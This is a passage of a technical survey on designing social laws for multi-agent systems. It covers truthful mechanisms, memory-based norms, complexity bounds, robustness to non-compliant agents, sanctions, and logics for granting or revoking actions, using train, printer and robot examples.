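The designer may not know how much a ban would harm an agent, and the agent may gain by lying about it. In Ågotnes's slides, agents report their goals and a weight for each, and the designer picks the law with the highest total value. If agents pay what they say a law is worth to them, or receive what they say they would lose under it, they can profit by hiding goals, changing the weights or inventing goals.

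The slides use a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism to solve this, in which each agent pays for the loss that its report causes the others. Telling the truth is then always best for each agent, but a truthful agent may still lose. In the example, the chosen law is worth 4 to one agent and causes the other a loss of 3. The first agent pays 3, while the second pays nothing but gets no compensation for its loss.

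In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026), the designer instead buys restrictions from the agents. The designer's objectives are ATL formulas, each with a value attached. Each agent privately knows how much it loses per forbidden action and reports a figure for that loss. The mechanism then chooses a law and pays the agents.

In their example, two agents write to a shared storage, and the system enters an error state if they break the rule of exclusive access. A forbidden action costs agent 1 10 and agent 2 15. Three of the eight laws they list are:

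| Law | Value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| No agent may write while the other has control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| The same, and an agent in control must write at once | 106 | 50 | 56 |

If the designer believed the reports and paid each agent the amount it reported, agent 1 could report 30 instead of 10. The second law would still look best, with a profit of 90 − 30 − 15 = 45, and agent 1 would receive 20 more than the ban costs it.

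To remove this incentive, the mechanism replaces each reported cost x with a higher *virtual cost*, x + F(x)/f(x), where f is the probability density of the agent's cost and F(x) is the probability that the cost is at most x. It then chooses the law that maximizes value minus virtual costs. It bases the payment for each ban on the highest cost the agent could have reported and still received that many bans. An agent's own report therefore affects whether the designer buys a restriction, but not how much the designer pays for it.

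Suppose the designer can choose only among the eight listed laws and considers every cost from 0 to 30 equally likely. Each agent's virtual cost is then twice the cost it reports. With truthful reports, the second law scores 90 − 20 − 30 = 40, no restrictions scores 32, and the other laws score less. Agent 1 could have reported up to 14 before the designer preferred no restrictions, and agent 2 up to 19, so the designer pays them those amounts. The designer's profit is 90 − 14 − 19 = 57, which is 8 less than if the costs had been public.

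Wu and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report, and that no agent expects to lose by taking part. Among all mechanisms in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and agents expect no loss, theirs gives the designer the highest expected profit. The proof assumes that the agents' costs are independent, that the designer knows their probability distributions, and that virtual cost never falls as true cost rises. Computing the mechanism is FP^NP-complete, and this problem too can be translated into integer linear programs.

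The proof also assumes that every forbidden action has the same cost for a given agent. Wu and colleagues defend this as a rough average for cases where agents can't estimate a separate cost for each action. In the train example, both lenient laws forbid two actions to each train, so they would have the same cost. This would hide the most important difference between them, which is that only one delays the express.

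A designer who maximises profit can also reject a safety law that is worth its cost. If agent 1's true cost were 16, the second storage law would score 90 − 32 − 30 = 28. Having no restrictions would score 32, so the designer would choose that and the error state would stay reachable, even though the law would be worth 59 after the agents' true costs. A designer who regards safety as essential should first rule out every law that doesn't ensure it, then compare the profits of the rest.

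Wu and colleagues call their method self-enforcing because the payments make agents willing to accept the law. But an agent that has received its payment can still gain by breaking the law, unless someone detects the violation and takes the money back.

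## Laws that depend on what has happened

The laws discussed so far forbid an action in a state no matter how the agents got there. Many ordinary rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a support desk accepts at most three requests a day from each customer. If the state of the system shows only whether a request has just come in, it can be the same after the first request of the day as after the third, so a law that depends only on the current state must forbid the same actions at both moments. The same problem arises with a rule that nobody may start an experiment before the ethics committee has approved it, if the state doesn't record the approval. The proof with Hamiltonian cycles relied on the same limitation.

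A designer can sometimes add a counter or a record of approvals to the state. But Alechina and colleagues argue that one cannot generally expect the state to contain a system's whole history, so they build memory into the law itself.

### A law with a memory

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, introduced laws of this kind. A *dynamic norm* is a machine with a finite number of memory states, one of which it starts in, and two rules:

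- The *output rule* determines which actions each agent may not perform.
- The *update rule* determines the next memory state.

Both rules depend on the current memory state and the current state of the system. At each step, the machine reads the system's state and determines which actions are banned, the agents choose among the remaining actions, and then the system and the machine both move to their next states. A constraint in the earlier sense is a dynamic norm with a single memory state.

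For the support desk, the machine counts a customer's requests from 0 to 3 and returns to 0 when a new day begins. The count must include the request the machine is currently reading, or the ban comes one step late and a fourth request can get through. The rule about experiments needs only two memory states, one before the approval and one after.

Under a dynamic norm, the system again behaves like a game model, whose states each pair an original state with a memory state. The norm is an ordinary constraint on this larger model, so a designer who already has a norm can check it with the usual ATL algorithm. Synthesis is harder than before because the designer doesn't know in advance what information about the past the norm will need to store.

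Huang and colleagues require a norm to leave at least one combination of actions in every situation, a condition that Alechina and colleagues don't include in their definition. Without it, a norm could achieve any strategic prohibition by forbidding a member of the coalition every action, since the coalition would then have no strategy. The rest of this section assumes that every agent always keeps at least one action.

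### Two rests after every piece of work

The main example from Alechina and colleagues has two agents, here called the worker and the client. The worker can only wait. The client can wait or ask. If the client asks, the next state is *work*, and if it waits, the next state is *rest*. The worker should get two rests in a row after every piece of work:

⟨⟨worker⟩⟩□(work → ○(rest ∧ ○rest)).

Since the worker has only one action, this means the same as "on every path". It is false without a law, because the client can ask at every step.

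A law without memory can achieve this objective on its own by forbidding the client ever to ask. A second demand excludes such laws:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□⟨⟨client⟩⟩◇work.

It means that the client can bring about a piece of work whatever has happened. The formula is trivially true immediately after a piece of work, but the first demand makes the next state a rest, where the client must be able to bring about another piece of work.

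No law without memory meets both demands. Under the second demand, the client must be able to reach *work* from the start. In *work*, the law must forbid asking, because a rest has to follow. The system then moves to *rest*, where the law must forbid asking again, because a second rest has to follow. But if a law without memory forbids asking in *rest* once, it always forbids it there, so the client can never get another piece of work.

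Two memory states are enough:

| Memory | State | Forbidden to the client | Next memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start or rest | nothing | 0 |
| 0 | work | asking | 1 |
| 1 | rest | asking | 0 |

Suppose the system is in *work* with memory 0. The client must wait, so the system moves to *rest* with memory 1. The client must wait again, so the system stays in *rest* and the memory returns to 0, where the client may ask. Each piece of work therefore guarantees the worker two rests, and the client can have the next piece at the third step. If the machine never left memory 0, it would forbid asking only in *work*, which would guarantee the worker only one rest.

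The machine that Alechina and colleagues published for this example has three memory states and reacts one step too late. It forbids nothing when *work* first appears, so the client can ask twice in a row and there is no rest after the first piece of work. The two-state machine above corrects this.

### Finding a norm by finding a strategy

A dynamic norm and a strategy with memory have much in common. Both read what happens in the system and respond to it, a strategy with an action and a norm with a set of bans. Alechina and colleagues use this to turn the search for a norm into a search for a strategy:

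1. Merge the norms already in force into one machine.
2. Add an extra agent, player 0, whose actions are sets of bans. In the example, there are two actions and two agents, so there are four possible bans and 16 sets of them.
3. Let the other agents choose only actions that player 0 has not banned.
4. Ask whether player 0 has a strategy under which the objective holds.
5. If it does, translate that strategy back into a norm.

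The fourth step needs a stronger language than ATL*. In ATL*, each new coalition in double brackets cancels the strategies chosen earlier, so player 0's strategy would lapse as soon as another coalition appeared in the formula. *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts* (Laroussinie and Markey, 2014) studies *ATL\* with strategy contexts*, in which agents keep following their chosen strategies until the formula replaces those strategies or releases the agents from them. Its coalition operator is written ⟨·A·⟩ instead of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

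The alarm game illustrates the difference. The formula

⟨·X·⟩(⟨·Y·⟩○alarm ∧ ⟨·Y·⟩○¬alarm)

is true, because X can adopt the strategy of picking 0, and Y can then either set off the alarm or prevent it. With double brackets in place of the new ones, the formula is false, because X would be free to pick either number again when Y's turn came. Laroussinie and Markey's own example resembles a social law. It expresses that a server has a policy under which no two clients ever use a resource at the same time, while each client can always get access eventually.

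For the first demand in the work example, the question becomes whether

⟨·0·⟩⟨·worker·⟩□(work → ○(rest ∧ ○rest))

is true in the enlarged game.

Two details of the published translation need repair, the first of which is timing. A norm's bans apply at once, but player 0's choice takes effect only at the next step, so player 0 would have to decide whether the client may ask at the next step before seeing whether the client asks at this one. Player 0 could not ban asking after a request and allow it after a wait, as the two-state machine does. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli 2019), on which Alechina and colleagues draw, avoids the delay by splitting every step into two phases. Player 0 chooses the bans in the first, and the agents act in the second. The translated formulas then refer only to every second state.

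The second detail is the translation of objectives that contain one coalition inside another. Alechina and colleagues replace every ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with ⟨·A·⟩, which keeps the outer coalition's strategy in force while the inner one is evaluated. As the alarm formula shows, this can change the meaning. The translation should release the other agents' strategies at that point and keep only player 0's, and the language has an operator for this. Permissions and prohibitions contain no nested coalitions, so the replacement is correct for them.

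Laroussinie and Markey decide such formulas by unfolding the game into a tree of all possible histories. A strategy then amounts to a labelling of the tree with moves, and an automaton that reads labelled trees can determine whether a suitable labelling exists. The automaton may grow exponentially with each further layer of strategies.

### Counting the exponentials

Alechina and colleagues show that synthesising a dynamic norm for an ATL* objective can be done in (k+1)-EXPTIME, which allows running times that are a tower of *k*+1 exponentials. Here *k* measures how often the question alternates between "there is" and "for every". It is typically 1 or 2, which gives 2EXPTIME or 3EXPTIME.

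| Objective | The question | k | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ | Is there a norm, and a strategy for A, such that φ holds for every response? | 1 | 2EXPTIME |
| Prohibition, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ | Is there a norm such that, for every strategy of A, there is a response that makes φ fail? | 2 | 3EXPTIME |
| Prohibition on all agents together | Is there a norm such that φ fails for every joint strategy? | 1 | 2EXPTIME |
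| A permission and a prohibition | Is there one norm that achieves both? | 2 | 3EXPTIME |

Alechina and colleagues do not list the result in the last row, but it follows from the same count, since the prohibition already introduces the second alternation.

For a *single* permission or prohibition, these bounds are far higher than necessary. Like a one-path law, a norm can oblige all the agents to follow one chosen path. With memory, it can also make the path continue differently each time it returns to the same state. A norm can therefore achieve ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ exactly when some path makes φ false, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ exactly when some path makes φ true. Finding such a path takes computer memory only polynomial in the size of the input, so the problem is in PSPACE, a class contained in EXPTIME. Perelli proves a PSPACE result by the same argument for norms that may switch off any action.

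Alechina and colleagues conjecture that their general bound is tight. Given the shortcut, it can be tight only for objectives that combine or nest several strategic formulas. Designers will often have such objectives, because they want to restrict some agents while leaving the others some choices.

Even a combined objective may allow norms that the designer did not intend. In the work example, both demands are met by a norm that obliges the client to ask at every third step and wait at the other two. The two-state machine also meets them, but lets the client decide when to ask. Alechina and colleagues suggest norms that constrain agents as little as possible as a topic for future research. *On Angels and Demons* (2026) cites a paper on a related problem, *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*.

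### Removing norms

Sometimes the designer has to remove a norm, because adding one can only shrink the set of actions available to an agent. For example, if an existing norm forbids everyone from driving faster than 20 miles per hour, adding another norm cannot allow ambulances to exceed that limit.

In the removal problem, several norms are in force and the designer has a new objective. The task is to find a set of norms whose removal makes the objective true. Suppose that in the work example the two-state machine is in force together with a second norm that forbids asking in *rest*. The client can then get at most one piece of work, at the very beginning. There are four options:

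| Norms removed | Two rests after work | Client can always get more work |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no |
| The two-state machine | no | no |
| The ban on asking in *rest* | yes | yes |
| Both | no | yes |

If the designer removes only the two-state machine, the client can ask again in *work*, but once it waits, it reaches *rest* and can never ask again. The designer can meet both demands only by removing the ban on asking in *rest*.

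Alechina and colleagues solve the general problem in the same way, by trying every set of norms and checking whether the objective holds under each. Ten norms give 1,024 sets, and the time grows exponentially with the number of norms. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the objective, as is checking ATL* formulas.

### Objectives without coalitions, and agents with goals

Huang and colleagues state their objectives in CTL, which cannot refer to coalitions. In their example, a producer makes one item at a time, and two consumers keep requesting it. The objective is for the producer to eventually serve every request on every path. When both consumers are waiting, a law without memory can forbid serving the first, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. In the first two cases, one consumer never gets anything. In the third, the producer may keep serving the same consumer forever.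 A norm with memory can achieve the objective by making the consumers take turns.

Allowing laws to use memory raises the complexity of synthesis even for CTL objectives, which contain no strategic operators. Finding a memoryless law is NP-complete. Finding a law with memory is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the system and the formula, and that law may need exponentially many memory states.

Norms that depend on past events are also harder for newcomers to recognise. Huang and colleagues consider a new agent that knows a list of possible norms, sees only part of the state, and must find out which norm is in force. Suppose one norm serves consumers in rotation and another serves them in the order of their requests. If every consumer always wants the same producer's item, both norms can lead to the same sequence of deliveries, and the newcomer cannot tell them apart. If it may cancel its request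 and ask again, it can find out which norm is in force, because this changes its place in the queue but not in the rotation. Deciding whether the newcomer will recognise the norm however it behaves takes polynomial time, but deciding whether some way of behaving would let it recognise the norm is PSPACE-complete.

Perelli assumes that the designer knows the agents' goals and expects them to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the example, two agents share files. Whatever one uploads, the other downloads a step later, and each wants to download again and again. The designer wants them never to download at the same time. Some equilibria satisfy this, such as one in which the agents take turns, but both agents uploading at every step is also an equilibrium. A norm that stops one agent from uploading at odd steps and the other at even steps prevents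 simultaneous downloads. It doesn't ensure that the agents get their files, because there is still an equilibrium in which neither uploads, since neither can improve its own downloads by starting to upload.

When the norm may switch off only certain actions, deciding whether it can make *some* equilibrium satisfy the designer's objective is 2EXPTIME-complete. Deciding whether it can make *every* equilibrium satisfy the objective is in 3EXPTIME. The same bounds hold if the designer pays once for each action that the norm can switch off, or if every ban uses energy from a battery that recharges at a fixed rate.

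Perelli left implementing a solver to future work. In their 2025 review of research on norm design, Shi and Naumov mention a few attempts to cope with the complexity by using heuristics or recasting the task as an optimisation problem. They also distinguish designing norms in advance from creating them while the system runs. For now, the theory may be most useful for checking norms that a designer has written by hand. The work example with its two-state machine has only four reachable pairs of state and memory, and checking ATL objectives on such a model takes polynomial time.

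### Learning norms from records of behaviour

All these methods need a model of the system. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from *traces*, which are finite records of the states a system went through. Each trace is labelled with whether the behaviour met the objective. In traffic data, for example, collisions might occur only after someone drove very fast. A speed limit would then be a useful norm, but "do not collide" would not, because drivers don't control collisions directly.

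Each norm consists of a condition, a prohibited property and a deadline. An agent violates the norm if the prohibited property occurs at the same time as the condition or after it, with no deadline in between. The task is to find a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace does.

This problem is NP-complete. The hardness proof translates 3-SAT into traces. One state is the condition, another is the prohibited state, and each variable has one state for "true" and one for "false". The traces force exactly one of each variable's two states to be a deadline. For each clause, a good trace runs from the condition through the states for the clause's three literals to the prohibited state. This trace complies with the norm only if at least one of those three states is a deadline, which corresponds to making the clause true. The problem is also NP-complete for obligations, for sets of norms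 of limited size, and for changing an existing norm as little as possible.

Sometimes no norm of this form fits the data. Dell'Anna and colleagues give a pair of traces that differ only in that the bad one repeats its first state. The work example contains such a pair:

- good: work, rest, rest
- bad: work, work, rest, rest

The first trace violates every norm of the fixed form that the second trace violates. For instance, if *work* is both the condition and the prohibited state, a single piece of work violates the norm. A dynamic norm can distinguish the traces by recording whether the previous state was *work*.

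A learned norm also has a weaker guarantee than a synthesised one, because synthesis covers every path of the model, while a learned norm is only certain to classify the recorded traces correctly. Agents may find new ways to cause the same harm once the norm is in force. Dell'Anna and colleagues enforce their norms with penalties such as fines, so agents can still break them.

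## Agents who may break the law

A designer who deletes an action from a game model assumes that nobody can perform it, whereas a fine leaves the action available. *Ruling the Blocks World* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, 2009) distinguishes two ways to make agents follow a rule: *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible, and *enforcement*, which leaves them possible but makes them irrational, usually by attaching a penalty, or *sanction*, to the forbidden action. A designer can also do neither and rely on voluntary compliance. On a railway, a device that applies the brakes at a red signal regiments the rule, a fine for passing the signal enforces it, and a rule that is only written in the rule book relies on the driver to comply.

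Some systems can regiment a rule after the agents have acted. For example, a database can let two users submit updates at once and cancel them if they conflict. Grossi and colleagues call such a condition on the result of an action a *retarded precondition*. It can target a bad combination of actions, which a ban on individual actions cannot do. But it only works where the system can undo the result, so it cannot prevent train crashes.

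Sanctions usually need someone to impose them. In Grossi and colleagues' model, an enforcer can punish or reward agents after they act. The enforcer is supposed to punish only violations, but this is also a rule that the enforcer may break. A second enforcer could watch the first, and so on. The chain ends only at a level where violations are impossible or sanctions are automatic. Boella and van der Torre proposed having the enforcers control each other, which avoids the chain but works only if they don't collude.

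### When one train disobeys

For the two trains, whether a crash is possible depends on which law is in force and who obeys it. The table covers three laws from the earlier sections and a new one, the *cautious* law:

| Law | Both obey | Only E obeys | Only W obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| β1 | no crash | crash possible | crash possible |
| Repaired β3 | no crash | no crash | crash possible |
| Lenient, W first | no crash | crash possible | crash possible |
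| Cautious | no crash | no crash | no crash |

The precautions in E's part of the repaired β3 let E prevent a crash on its own. W's part doesn't let W do the same, because in q5, where both trains are waiting, it obliges W to enter, and the trains crash if E enters too.

β1 lets E stay in the tunnel while W waits outside (q7), so a disobedient W can drive into it. The lenient law lets E enter while W is still inside (q6), and if W doesn't leave at that step, they crash. Both laws rely on the other train's obedience to make a permitted action safe.

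If each train's obedience is to be enough, neither may enter from q5, because the other might do the same. But if both obey in q5, they then wait forever. The law therefore has to keep obedient trains out of q5 altogether. The cautious law does this with twelve bans:

- In q0, where both trains are away, W moves and E idles.
- In q1 and q3, where one train is waiting and the other is away, the waiting train enters and the other idles.
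- In q5, both idle.
- In q6 and q7, where one train is in the tunnel and the other is waiting, the train inside leaves and the other idles.

When one train is in the tunnel and the other is away (q2 and q4), the law allows both trains any action. If both obey it, they never reach q5, and every clause of O3 holds, so each train can always get round the circuit.

The protection covers only crashes. If E breaks the law once by moving in q0, both trains arrive outside the tunnel at the same time, and if both obey from then on, neither moves again. No law can guarantee O3 if only one train obeys, because the other could always enter the tunnel first and stay there forever.

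### Whose obedience is enough

Agents may break a law for many reasons. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, mention participants who never learn of the rules because a message fails. Others may see no benefit in complying, and a computer virus may break rules to no one's benefit. In the longer version of that paper, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, define when a law survives such behaviour. For a given law and objective:

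- A coalition C is *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever all members of C comply, whoever else complies.
- C is *necessary* if the objective holds only when all members of C comply.
- The law's *resilience* is the largest number k such that the objective holds whenever at most k agents disobey.

For the repaired β3 and the objective of avoiding crashes, {E} is both sufficient and necessary, and the resilience is 0. The cautious law has a resilience of 1.

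The words "whoever else complies" matter because an objective that is met when some agents comply can fail when more do. Under the repaired β3, E can be in the tunnel exactly two steps after the start if only W complies, but not if E complies too, so {W} is not sufficient for this objective. This cannot happen with *universal* objectives, which only require something to hold on every path, because additional compliance only removes paths.

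In the main example from Ågotnes and colleagues, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. They take turns to pick up or release equipment. Person *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. The law requires anyone who has everything they need to release it all at their next turn. The objective is that, from any point on, everyone will eventually get what they need. Some other rules, such as not taking equipment one doesn't need, are built into the model, so nobody can break them.

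| Situation | Smallest sufficient groups | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| All four, with the needs above | {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} | 0 |
| *a* has left | any two of the remaining three | 1 |
| All four, each needing only a PC | any two | 2 |

In the first situation, *a* and *b* are both necessary because either could keep the only printer. Their obedience isn't enough, because *c* and *d* could keep both scanners. Once *a* has left, nobody else needs the printer, and if one person keeps a scanner, the rest can still use the other one. In the last situation, two people can each keep a PC forever while the other two share the third.

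A list of key agents or a number cannot always specify who must comply. Ågotnes and colleagues describe a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Their logic can state such conditions directly by extending CTL with an operator ⟨P⟩φ. The formula means that there is a group with property P whose compliance makes φ true.

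Checking whether a given coalition is sufficient is co-NP-complete. A computer can quickly verify a counterexample, which is a larger group whose compliance fails to achieve the objective, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. The proof turns a propositional formula into a system with one agent for each variable. A variable counts as true if its agent disobeys and thereby keeps a certain path open. Every group of disobedient agents then corresponds to a truth assignment, and the law achieves its objective for all such groups exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Checking necessity or a given level of resilience is also co-NP-complete. For universal objectives, checking sufficiency takes only polynomial time, because only the case where nobody outside the coalition complies needs checking.

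Finding a robust law is harder still. If the designer trusts the members of C, finding a law for which C is sufficient is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP. The law must work for every group of law-abiding agents that includes C, and checking this is co-NP-complete even once the designer has guessed the right law.

ATL gives a much faster test in one important case. Let φ be propositional, such as ¬crash, and let the objective be that φ always holds. A law for which C is sufficient exists exactly when ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□φ is true at the start:

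- If C can force φ to hold forever, the designer forbids its members every action except those their strategy prescribes.
- If C is sufficient for some law, its members can force φ by choosing any permitted action in each state.

When C contains every agent, this is the same as the earlier feasibility test for propositional objectives. In the train example, ⟨⟨E⟩⟩□¬crash and ⟨⟨W⟩⟩□¬crash are both true, so for either train, the designer can write a law that prevents a crash as long as that train obeys it.

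Disobedience can also be measured by counting illegal steps instead of disobedient agents. A logic by French and colleagues, which Ågotnes and colleagues discuss, covers paths with at most one illegal step, whoever takes it. On these paths, the cautious law still prevents crashes, but it doesn't preserve O3, because one illegal step can lead to the permanent standstill in q5.

### What agents can achieve when others disobey

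Unlike the designer, an agent inside the system asks what it can achieve given how the others are likely to behave. Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*, summarise an extension of ATL by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, called *Social Laws and Anti-Social Behaviour*. It distinguishes the strategies physically possible for an agent from those legally possible, and examines what agents can force when some obey the laws and others do not.

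The extension also defines *social belief*. An agent socially believes whatever is true in every state that it considers possible and that lawful behaviour can lead to. A train that is in the tunnel and cannot see the other train may socially believe that it is alone there, because lawful behaviour never leads to a state with both trains inside. The belief can be false if the other train has broken the law.

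Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, attach two assumptions to each coalition in an ATL formula, one about how its members behave and one about how everyone else behaves. A formula can express, for example, that an agent can force φ while obeying the law even if the others ignore it. The rules may also apply to a coalition as a whole.

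The example again has two trains, one at each end of a tunnel. Each can wait or go. If both go at the same time, they crash, but if one goes first, the other can follow safely. One rule forbids the trains from going at the same time, and another forbids the second train from waiting. Without any assumption about the second train, the first cannot guarantee that both get through. If the second is sure to obey its rule against waiting, the first can wait and then go. If the second is sure to disobey that rule, the first can go at once. Either way, the first train can guarantee that both get through because it can predict what the second will do.

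The second train is worse off because if it obeys its own rule and goes, the first may go too. The trains can then crash without either having broken a rule addressed to it alone, since the ban on going together applies only to the pair. Checking formulas of this logic takes polynomial time in the number of transitions, the size of the set of rules and the length of the formula.

Knobbout and Dastani also examine who controls whether a violation occurs. In their model, an agent violates a rule if the system moves to a state that the forbidden action could have led to, even if the agent did something else. This resembles a monitor that sees the results of actions but not the actions themselves. An agent can then appear to have broken a rule through no fault of its own, so they define three increasingly strict requirements:

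- No coalition can force the remaining agents into a violation.
- Every coalition has a strategy that guarantees that it commits no violation.
- Avoiding the forbidden actions is always enough to avoid a violation.

The alarm game shows the gap between the first two. If the alarm itself counts as a violation by X, X cannot be sure of avoiding a violation, even though Y cannot force one. If the designer also fines violations, X will be fined when it is unlucky.

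### Putting a price on an outcome

In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan add sanctions to the logic. Their norms have conditions and deadlines, like those that Dell'Anna and colleagues learn from traces, but each also carries a sanction. In an online marketplace, for instance, a buyer who has received goods might have to pay before a certain event or be fined. Regimented norms carry a special sanction, and the model excludes every path on which an agent would incur it. Other sanctions work like fines or taxes, so the path remains but the model records the penalty.

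CTLS, the single-agent version, adds a limit on sanctions to CTL's path formulas, so it can express that some path leads to φ without any sanction. ATLS does the same for coalitions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤Z φ means that A has a strategy that guarantees φ and keeps its members' sanctions within Z, whatever the others do. Z may list several kinds of sanction, each with its own limit. The negation, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤Z φ, expresses the strategic prohibition that A cannot guarantee φ unless it is prepared to incur sanctions above Z.

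For the trains, suppose W incurs one fine for every step it spends in the tunnel while E is waiting. W can still keep E from ever having the tunnel to itself by driving in and staying there, but if E waits patiently, the bill grows without limit. W also has no cheaper method. If W leaves while E is waiting, E can enter alone at the next step, and if W never enters, E can go in first. So

¬⟨⟨W⟩⟩≤k □¬(inE ∧ ¬inW)

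is true at the start for every finite number k of fines. With no limit on the fines, W regains the power.

Checking a CTLS formula against a system together with its norms is PSPACE-complete. Whether a state violates a norm depends on the path that led there. Alechina and colleagues state that ATLS checking is also in PSPACE, but in their proof they overlook how large a strategy can be. Their procedure guesses a whole strategy and then checks the remaining paths. That strategy may have to depend on which norms are in force, and n norms allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

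The stated bound can hold only if PSPACE equals EXPTIME, because ATLS checking is EXPTIME-hard. Two norms can store one bit, since visiting one state brings the first norm into force and cancels the second, and visiting another state does the reverse. An agent that later acts on the wrong value of the bit incurs a sanction. Two opposing agents that must avoid sanctions can therefore play any game on a memory of polynomial size, and deciding who wins such games is EXPTIME-complete in general.

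### When compliance is a choice

To predict whether W will pay the fines, the designer has to know how much W values blocking the tunnel. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) gives each agent a ranked list of goals, written as CTL formulas. An agent's utility is the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees. Before the system starts, each agent decides once whether to comply with a proposed law or defect.

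In their example, two agents want the same resource. Whoever has it can keep it or hand it over. Without a law, both agents reach rank 4 out of 8, where it always remains possible to get the resource again. A law that obliges the holder to hand it over at every step raises both to rank 6, where each is certain to keep getting it back. If only one agent complies, the other reaches rank 7, because it also has the option of keeping the resource for good, and the one that complies stays at rank 4. The table shows each agent's gain over having no law, with agent 1's first:

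| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer universal compliance to having no law, but each gains by breaking the law if the other complies. Universal compliance, which the designer wants, is therefore the only combination in the table that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Ågotnes and colleagues call a law a *Nash implementation* if universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium. The designer can check a given law in polynomial time by comparing each agent's utility when all comply with its utility when it alone defects. Deciding whether some non-empty law has this property is NP-complete, even for two agents. Deciding whether some law would make every agent better off if all complied is also NP-complete, even for a single agent.

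The definition of a Nash implementation doesn't include the designer's objective, so a law can be stable without achieving it. A designer who wants a stable law that achieves the objective has to add the objective as a condition. The problem stays in NP, because checking the objective also takes polynomial time.

Ranked goals can give an agent a reason to obey the law, whereas comparing its powers never does. Suppose each train's only goal is that no path leads to a crash. Under the repaired β3, E achieves this goal by complying and fails to achieve it by defecting. W's choice makes no difference as long as E complies, so W gains nothing by defecting. Universal compliance is therefore a Nash equilibrium. When everyone obeys, a law cannot harm an agent whose goals all concern what happens on every path, and it cannot benefit an agent whose goals only require some path to exist.

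In *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), Bulling and Dastani combine game models with norms and sanctions, an approach they introduced in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011). They express the agents' preferences in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a single course of events. The designer can then check whether given norms and sanctions produce the desired behaviour when agents play a Nash equilibrium, or whether any norms and sanctions exist that would do so. These problems lie at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and co-NP form the first level, Σ₂ᵖ belongs to the second, and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every".

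Even if the designer has the agents' preferences right, this may not be enough to ensure that they follow the law. Ågotnes and colleagues point out in their work on robustness that some objectives have no law that all rational agents would follow, and that large open systems will contain irrational agents anyway. Penalties apply to more situations, but violations can be hard to detect, and a designer may be unable to punish someone in another country.

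Whether the designer needs to know the agents' preferences depends on the kind of guarantee:

| Guarantee | Preferences needed? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody performs the forbidden action (regimentation) | no | control over every way of performing it |
| The objective holds if C complies (robustness) | no | C actually complying |
| A cannot force φ without exceeding Z (ATLS) | no | detecting and penalising every violation |
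| A will not try to force φ because of the penalty | yes | A acting on its preferences |
| Nobody gains by defecting alone (Nash implementation) | yes | the others complying |

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. If W values blocking E more than any sum of money, the ATLS formula about the fines is still true, but W stays in the tunnel and pays.

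## Granting and revoking actions, and what agents learn from it

If train W would rather pay its fines than leave the tunnel, the designer may want to change the rules again. The SLAM language already lets a formula name a law, but a SLAM law can only restrict agents. ATL-D, the logic that Galimullin and colleagues present in *I Would If I Could*, can also give agents new actions. It adds three kinds of formula to ATL:

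- [φ : α → A]⁺ψ: ψ is true once the agents in A have received action α in every state where φ is true.
- [φ : α → A]⁻ψ: ψ is true once the agents in A have lost α in every state where φ is true.
- has(a, α): agent a has action α available now.

As in SLAM, a revocation has no effect on an agent in any state where it would leave that agent with no action. The model fixes in advance where every combination of actions leads, including combinations that the agents cannot yet perform, so an update only enables or disables transitions that are already defined.

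### The oxygen tank

Two robots, r1 and r2, carry an oxygen tank to Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. The tank is too heavy for one robot, so it moves only if both go the same way:

| Tank is in | Both go left | Both go right | They go different ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | balcony | Bob's room | salon |
| Balcony | Bob's room | salon | balcony |
| Bob's room | salon | balcony | Bob's room |

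The tank starts in the salon. Robot r1 can go left or right, but r2 cannot turn and can only go left. The only route to Bob therefore leads across the balcony, which is too warm for the tank. No list of forbidden actions solves this, because any law that keeps the tank off the balcony also prevents it from reaching Bob.

The designer first grants r2 the missing move everywhere, with [true : right → {r2}]⁺. The robots can now get the tank to Bob in one step from the salon, but they can still take it to the balcony. The designer therefore revokes r1's left move outside Bob's room:

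[true : right → {r2}]⁺ [¬atBob : left → {r1}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(atBob R ¬warm).

R is the release operator, and the last part means that the tank stays out of warm places up to and including the moment it reaches Bob. The formula is true in the salon. If r2 goes right, the tank arrives at the next step, and if r2 goes left, it stays where it is.

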